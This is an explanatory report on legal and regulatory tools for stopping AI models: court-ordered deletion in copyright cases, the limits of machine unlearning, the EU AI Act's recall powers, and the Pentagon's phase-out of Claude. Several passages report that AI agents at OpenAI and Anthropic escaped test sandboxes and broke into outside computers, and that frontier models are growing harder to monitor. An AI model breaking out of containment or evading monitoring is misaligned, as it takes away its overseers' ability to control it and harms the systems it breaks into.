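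In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court ruled separately on training a model and on acquiring the data. Anthropic's founders downloaded about seven million pirated books in 2021, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential*. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. He ruled that building a library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic then faced a jury trial over the library. Edward Lee, a law professor, simulated the outcome with Claude's help and estimated a 59% chance of damages above $10 billion.

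Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of the roughly 480,000 books covered. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made of them. The settlement let Anthropic keep its models, which makes sense if training was lawful. Under the reasoning in Everalbum, Anthropic would also have had to delete any model it had developed even partly with the pirated files.

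In 2026, a US appeals court came closest to the question of deletion in the case of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. On September 29, the Third Circuit upheld the finding that Ross had infringed copyright, in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The trial judge had sent up only two questions, whether Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair, so the appeals court was not asked to decide what should happen to the tool. Ross had already gone out of business. The judges also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. By early December 2026,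 no US court appeared to have ordered a developer to destroy a general-purpose model.

A German court came closer after GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were stored in the models themselves, so each model contained an unlawful copy. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which OpenAI had relied on, lets people copy works to analyse them but does not cover a model that retains them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in answers, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. The judgment was open to appeal.

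The Munich court did not order OpenAI to destroy a model, but its ban on storing the lyrics could have nearly the same effect. A filter that blocked the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers would satisfy only the part of the injunction that covers output. To comply with the storage ban, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics of nine songs from the models or stop using those models in Germany.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. The evidence in the Munich case helps reconcile the two rulings, since the judges there had seen outputs that reproduced the lyrics almost word for word. If courts follow this distinction, developers can reduce the risk of being ordered to delete a model by training it in ways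 that limit memorisation.

### Copies and descendants of a deleted model

A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can delete every copy, but many models are also held by others. Microsoft, for instance, has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so an order against OpenAI would have to deal with Microsoft's copies as well. The order against Rite Aid required the company to find everyone outside government who had received the images or the models, tell them to delete what they had, and ask for written confirmation, but it did not require the recipients to comply. When anyone can download a model, as with DeepSeek's, there is no list of recipients to notify.

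Developers also build new models from existing ones, either by adjusting a finished model with new data (fine-tuning) or by training a new model on an old one's answers (distillation). Which of these models an order covers depends on its wording. The table applies two of the FTC's wordings to a model trained on unlawfully used photos. No court has settled the harder cases.

| System | "Developed … using" the users' data (Everalbum) | "Derived" from the photos (Rite Aid) |
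| --- | --- | --- |
| The model trained on the photos | Covered | Covered |
| The same model after fine-tuning on lawful photos | Covered | Covered |
| A new model distilled from the first one's answers | Arguable | Probably covered, because the answers are derived data |
| A new model that shares only the first one's design | Probably not covered | Arguable |

Frontier developers use each generation of models to help write code and produce training data for the next, so a broad reading of "derived" could require them to delete every later model. A narrow reading would let a developer distil the forbidden model into a new one and then delete the original. Whoever drafts an order against such a company would need to specify which later models it covers.

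### Why removing one source usually means retraining

Destroying a whole model because of a few photos or songs looks excessive, so a court might prefer to have only their influence removed. This is difficult because of how training works. At each step *t*, the computer takes a batch of data *x*ₜ and corrects the model's numbers *θ*ₜ a little:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *L* measures the model's error on the batch, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the correction. Each correction depends on the numbers left by all the earlier ones. An unlawful photo used at step 1,000 therefore slightly changes every later correction, so an engineer can't remove its effect by subtracting the photo's own correction. The sure way to remove it is to go back to a saved version from before step 1,000 and train again from there without the photo.

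Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make this cheaper. The developer splits the data at random into *S* parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove one item, it retrains only the model that saw the item. If a court orders the removal of *k* items, the share of the models that need retraining is, on average, 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. With 20 parts:

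| Items to remove | Average share of models to retrain |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The method therefore works much better for one person's request than for a deletion order covering thousands of users. A developer could instead put each source of data in its own part, but would have to guess in advance which sources might turn out to be unlawful. Many small models also tend to perform worse than one large model trained on all the data.

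The cheaper alternative to deleting a model is to train it further until it stops reproducing the unwanted material, but this can hide the material without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested language models treated this way and found that those meant to stay useful for other tasks retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the models' numbers to save memory, as engineers routinely do, raised the figure to 83%. A court that accepted this kind of unlearning in place of deletion would need an independent expert to try to recover the material, because a developer could sincerely swear that it was gone and be mistaken.

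## The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a general-purpose AI model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Unlike a deletion order, this power can be used against a dangerous model trained on lawful data. The Commission's AI Office handles these cases.

On September 11, 2026, after the summer's agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

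### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to the news site Euractiv without naming the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

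Developers of models with "systemic risk" got additional questions. Such models are the most capable ones and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks, and the summer's break-ins arguably involved both.

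Euronews reported on October 14 in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

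The Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response. It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission makes such requests under Article 91, which lets it ask a provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) for the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to check compliance. The August requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it may not answer falsely. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others and obliges the provider to supply the information, so a developer would be unwise to refuse a request because it is called "simple".

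### Whether the Act covers models used only inside a company

Lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on the incidents, because both companies' agents escaped during tests and the Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Their argument applies well to the July breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

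The Commission's best reply is Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

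The two provisions are compatible if Article 55 covers the further development of models that are already on the market. The July case would then depend on which models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If OpenAI was already offering it in the EU, the company would find it hard to argue that the Act did not apply to that model at all. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

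The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

A recital (an explanatory passage that guides judges but does not bind them) exempts developers' use of their own models for purely internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential for offering a product to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act might therefore cover a finished model that a developer uses only to run or improve its public chatbot, even though no customer uses the model directly.

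The date of the July breach causes a separate problem. Developers' obligations had applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for something it did before the fines applied. Its September escape came after that date, but was less serious. (Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

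### The steps from a request to a recall

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Structured dialogue | Negotiate safeguards with the provider | Optional, before it requests a measure |
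| Request for measures (Article 93) | Have the provider comply, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |

The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A panel of scientists that advises the Commission can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert about a risk.

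In a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. According to the text of Article 93 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, the Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Such a commitment is an undertaking, like the one X gave over Grok. Binding commitments seem the most likely outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic if the Commission pursues them, because both have already adopted safeguards they could offer.

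Article 93 is oddly drafted. The text in the European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure:

- The Commission may have a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and representation in the EU.
- It may demand mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
- It may have the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model.

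The first measure does not cover Article 55, which the agent incidents may have breached. The Commission would have to evaluate a model before it could demand better sandboxes under the second measure. The third measure, the harshest, only has to be necessary and appropriate.

Read literally, then, the Act would let the Commission recall a model without the evaluation it needs before asking for a safer model. A court would be unlikely to accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A recital to the Act, reproduced on the website Springlex, also describes withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing the provider's obligations, which suggests that the Commission would have to identify a breach.

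The provider has the procedural rights that EU law gives to makers of ordinary products. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, although in an urgent case it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it. The Commission could therefore stop the sale of a model within weeks without first persuading a judge, as the American plaintiffs had to do.

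Article 93 sets no conditions for resuming a model's availability after the Commission restricts it. The provider would have to infer what to fix from the stated grounds for the restriction.

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not used Article 93 against either company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reported. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

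Uuk describes an open letter from three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, for example about their use of computing power. They have a point, because the most demanding duties depend largely on developers' own declarations.

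### The maximum fine

Article 93 only allows the Commission to "request" action, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that ignores a request. It can also fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules on models, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response.

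For an invented provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum is €600 million because that is more than €15 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for a provider with a turnover below €500 million.

The fine may be too small to enforce a withdrawal. If a provider earned €5 billion a year in the EU, a quarter of its turnover, and all of that EU revenue depended on the model, the revenue would match the €600 million fine in about 44 days. A provider that expected only one fine could therefore lose less by ignoring the Commission than by withdrawing the model for two months. The Commission could open another case and fine it again, but Article 101 sets no daily penalty for continued refusal.

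### The route for AI systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build with models, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it requires the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days, according to the text on Springlex.

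If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from its national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and unless one of them objects within three months, authorities across the EU must restrict the system too. This power is stronger than the one in Article 93 because it includes a deadline and a ban that the authority can impose directly.

Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, but national authorities have had little to enforce with it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the requirements for "high-risk" systems, which were due to start the same day, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

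| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2026 in the general timetable | August 2, 2028 |

The original Act had already given regulated products an extra year, until August 2027, so the amendment delays their requirements by one year rather than two. Authorities can still act against practices that the Act prohibits. From December 2, 2026, these include offering AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. This prohibition covers only sale and use, and a recital states that it should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

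The amendments also give the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. The Office has the powers of a national authority over these systems, including those in Article 79. It can inspect company premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the invented provider. The Commission may therefore have more power over ChatGPT than over the model behind it. However, it could generally use these powers only if the rules on systems were breached, and those rules include little about how OpenAI contains agents in its own tests.

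### What a restriction or recall would not stop

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A developer that is still training a model has not yet supplied it to anyone. So the Commission could restrict the supply of one model while its developer trained a more capable successor, even in a European data centre.

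Demanding mitigation is a more promising way for the Commission to restrict training. Article 93 does not list the permitted mitigation measures, so the Commission could try to make a provider pause a training run until its sandboxes had passed an external test. The Commission would have to connect the run to the systemic risk of a model that the Act covers, and the provider would rely on the research exclusion. A provider could also use a structured dialogue with the Commission to offer a pause in training, which would avoid that dispute.

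The Commission may know about a training run that it can't stop. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training ends.

A developer can easily recall a model that runs only on its own computers by cutting off customers in the EU, but a downloadable model is much harder to recall. The Act defines a recall, for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to achieve" their return to the provider, their removal from service or the disabling of their use. If the same definition applies to models, a provider could perhaps comply by deleting its download page, asking other sites to remove their copies and telling known users to stop. Even then, all the existing copies might keep working, and many open licences do not let the provider revoke permission to use them.

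Article 93 applies to providers, so it also leaves out most companies that adapt a downloaded model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission's power over downloadable models is therefore most useful before release, when it could still keep the files from spreading, but the research exclusion is also strongest then.

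A provider can also leave the EU market. The Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer models in the EU, but not models they offer only elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The invented provider would lose €5 billion a year by leaving, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate unless the Commission asked for something more expensive, such as a long halt to training. If it left, it could keep developing models, and its agents could still escape and break into computers in Europe.

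## Exit plans and the US government's phase-out of Claude

An exit plan is meant to reduce disruption when a developer leaves a market or a customer stops using its model. If the developer leaves, its customers have to replace the model or manage without one. In the case of Claude, the US government was the customer that left. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's model, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Some civilian agencies cut off access the same day, but the Pentagon took more than seven months.

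### What goes into an exit plan

Under the Australian government's technical criteria for AI, an agency that retires a system must first set out which components it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why. It must also analyse the impact on its operations, its legal duties and the people affected, to find out what else depends on the system and what the agency will need in its place. The agency must then tell employees, partners and users about the schedule, the reasons and any effects on them.

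Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts earlier, with the decision to switch a system off. The relevant part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, advises organisations to set thresholds for incidents that trigger a shutdown and to make sure people know who is responsible for it. NIST also recommends having backup systems, preserving material for investigators and setting criteria for returning a repaired system to service. Because it includes those criteria, the guidance covers suspensions as well as permanent exits.

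A full exit plan has about eight parts. The table gives an example of each for a fictional city council that rents a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits.

| Part of the plan | What the council might write |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 2% of sampled answers are wrong, or the supplier ends the contract |
| Person in charge | The head of benefits can switch the chatbot off without asking anyone |
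| Inventory of dependencies | The website, the phone line, and a contractor's letter-writing tool that uses the same model |
| Replacement | A second supplier's model, already tested, or extra staff |
| Data | The supplier returns the chat logs within 30 days and deletes its copies |
| Records | The council keeps the logs for as long as claimants can appeal |
| Notice | Claimants and staff hear four weeks ahead, or the same day in an emergency |
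| Check that it stays off | The council cancels its access keys and looks for leftover use every month |

Neither the Australian criteria for a plan nor the NIST guidance mentions the last item. It is easy to neglect because a forgotten access key or a contractor's software can keep a system in use long after its official end.

### Where the law requires one

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact AI system that lacks minimum safeguards, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place, including testing before use, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

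The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside digital service that supports a critical or important function. That would include a rented AI model that screens payments for fraud. A firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It has to document the plan, test it and identify alternatives. Its contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running.

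A bank therefore has to plan its exit before it has a reason to leave, whereas M-25-21 mainly covers when an agency must stop using an AI system. Neither rule prepared the Pentagon to stop using Claude, because M-25-21 exempts national security systems.

### Two accounts of the contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By August 2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

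The government said Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also cited an executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and complained that Anthropic was growing hostile in the press.

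Anthropic says it knew the limits of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

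The evidence on control favours Anthropic. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. The company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access and argued instead that the company might plant unwanted behaviour in a future version. This fear is harder to dismiss because nobody can fully inspect a model. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Michael also weakened his own case by emailing Amodei on March 4, the day after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a risk, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

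The government's better argument is that a customer does not have to buy on terms it dislikes. Anthropic never disputed this, and the legal dispute was about everything the government did beyond stopping its purchases.

### What the government ordered

On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

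Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Trump announced his order on social media the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth followed with a post barring military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In early March he issued formal determinations under two statutes.

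| Measure | What it required | What the courts did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, some after six months | Blocked in March, permanently after an August ruling |
| Hegseth's post | No military contractor does any business with Anthropic | Blocked in March, permanently after an August ruling |
| Determination under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | No Anthropic products in procurements for national security systems | Blocked in March, permanently after an August ruling |
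| Determination under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | No Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | Left in force in April, upheld in September |

The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo giving Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The California court dates the memo March 5, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it March 6, so the deadline fell on September 1 or 2.

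Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts the Pentagon's use of a rarely invoked statute with winding down a contract through ordinary procurement channels. The second option was available, and would have ended the Pentagon's use of Claude without affecting the company's other customers.

### Two courts and two results

On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the second statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Like the chatbot subscribers in *Buist*, Anthropic wanted an injunction to block a stop.

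Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted an injunction on March 26. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026) reports that the injunction barred all the defendant agencies from implementing or enforcing Trump's order. It also halted Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first determination, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from choosing another supplier. Lin wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)).

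The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other determination, which rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. Like the Supreme Court in *Winter*, it gave military needs great weight.

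On August 27, six months after Trump's post, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the Pentagon had broken the first statute's rules, in part because the record did not show that it had considered any milder measure. Her final order permanently blocks the measures but still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

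The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later on the second determination. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two of the three judges thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work, but did not revive the orders Lin had blocked, so civilian agencies could still use Claude.

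The two courts applied different statutes and also interpreted much the same events differently. Lin treated the security rationale as a pretext, while the appeals judges accepted it as a reasonable judgment by the official responsible. The appeals judges' approach leaves suppliers with little protection. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this prediction on only three major cases since 2018.

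Anthropic's lawyers also pointed out that the Pentagon had called Claude a security risk while requiring that it remain available for up to six more months. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because removing a system during a war can be more dangerous than keeping a doubtful one for a while. But if the Pentagon could tolerate the risk for six months, it probably had time to hear Anthropic's side first.

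### How far the phase-out went

Several civilian agencies acted within hours. On February 27, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, removed Anthropic's models from its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. By the end of the following week, Treasury staff had lost access. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

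These exits show little sign of planning. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Under the Australian criteria, an agency identifies its dependencies and alternatives before it sets a shutdown date.

The March injunction let civilian agencies bring Claude back. In April, according to news reports cited in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were starting to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported that a government-wide offer of Claude at $1 per user would run until October 31. For agencies that returned to Anthropic, the order that Trump had presented as permanent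 was therefore a short suspension.

The Pentagon continued removing Claude but missed its end-of-August target for finishing because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report based on BBC reporting. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

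BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. About a week later, Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). Palantir sells the main system that had used Claude, so Sankar had an interest in describing a smooth change.

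### Why leaving took seven months

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. Nearly three weeks later, however, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

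Some of the delay was unavoidable. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operations, and a competitor's model presumably needs similar checks. Security vetting takes longer than testing, and Anthropic needed 18 months to get its Top Secret clearance. A six-month exit is therefore realistic only if another cleared supplier is already available.

The Pentagon could have avoided some of the delay by preparing a second supplier. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the department would now use several. NIST gives the same advice about backup systems, and the Pentagon would have needed a backup just as much if Anthropic had gone bankrupt or suffered a serious security breach.

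He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Some officials who used the Pentagon's general AI platform were less enthusiastic. One told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform's missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is partly unfair to the replacement models. But staff who find the approved tools much worse have a reason to go back to using Claude privately, which a monthly check of official systems would not detect.

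### Dependence on contractors

Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude was through other companies' products. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, a system that helps commanders choose targets, and the military was using it in Iran when the order came (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). To remove a model from a contractor's product, an agency needs the contractor to find a substitute, adapt the product and test it again, because cancelling the agency's own subscription does not remove the model.

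Smaller dependencies are harder to find. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products built partly with Claude's help. If an engineer used Claude to write a few hundred lines of a logistics program, the program may never connect to Anthropic, and it is unclear whether removing Claude means rewriting those lines. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Contractors that already kept an inventory would have found this much easier.

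Hegseth's original ban went far beyond removing Claude from military products. It would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the government's measures. One partner switched to another developer's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a broad ban. A narrower order would also have been easier to carry out, because contractors could have focused on the systems that mattered to national security.

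### A customer leaving and a developer stopping

The Pentagon's exit did not stop Anthropic from developing AI. While officials were removing Claude, the company announced Mythos and continued to sell its models to others. The exit also did not reduce the military's use of AI, because the military replaced Claude with other companies' models. Laws that would stop AI development need a different kind of power from the one the Pentagon used to remove Claude.

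If Anthropic had stopped offering Claude to the military, the withdrawal would also have been incomplete, because the company cannot switch off the copies already installed on the Pentagon's systems. It could have refused to supply newer versions and sued over continued use, but it would have needed the Pentagon's cooperation to end that use quickly. A developer whose models run on a customer's own systems therefore has no practical way to withdraw them unless the contract includes a clause on removal.

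A large customer can still influence a developer by threatening to leave. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government used that pressure to demand fewer restrictions on Claude, and Anthropic lost the business when it refused. According to Scientific American, its replacement, OpenAI, first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then hastily added limits on surveillance after criticism from the public and its own staff.

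## American bans and bills that would let government halt AI

A government normally needs a statute to stop other people from using or building an AI system, though not to stop buying it. In May 2026 Minnesota enacted a statute against "nudification" tools, which turn a photo of a real person into a realistic fake nude. A federal appeals court paused the law five months later. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three measures that would let officials halt whole models, but Congress had passed none.

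### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The law applies to website operators, software developers and others who offer such tools. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, they may not let users generate a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Each violation can cost a company up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. The ban passed with 197 lawmakers in favor and one against, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

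The ban stops one function of a service that is already running. A company can comply by adding an effective filter, and can keep its model, its training data and the service's other functions.

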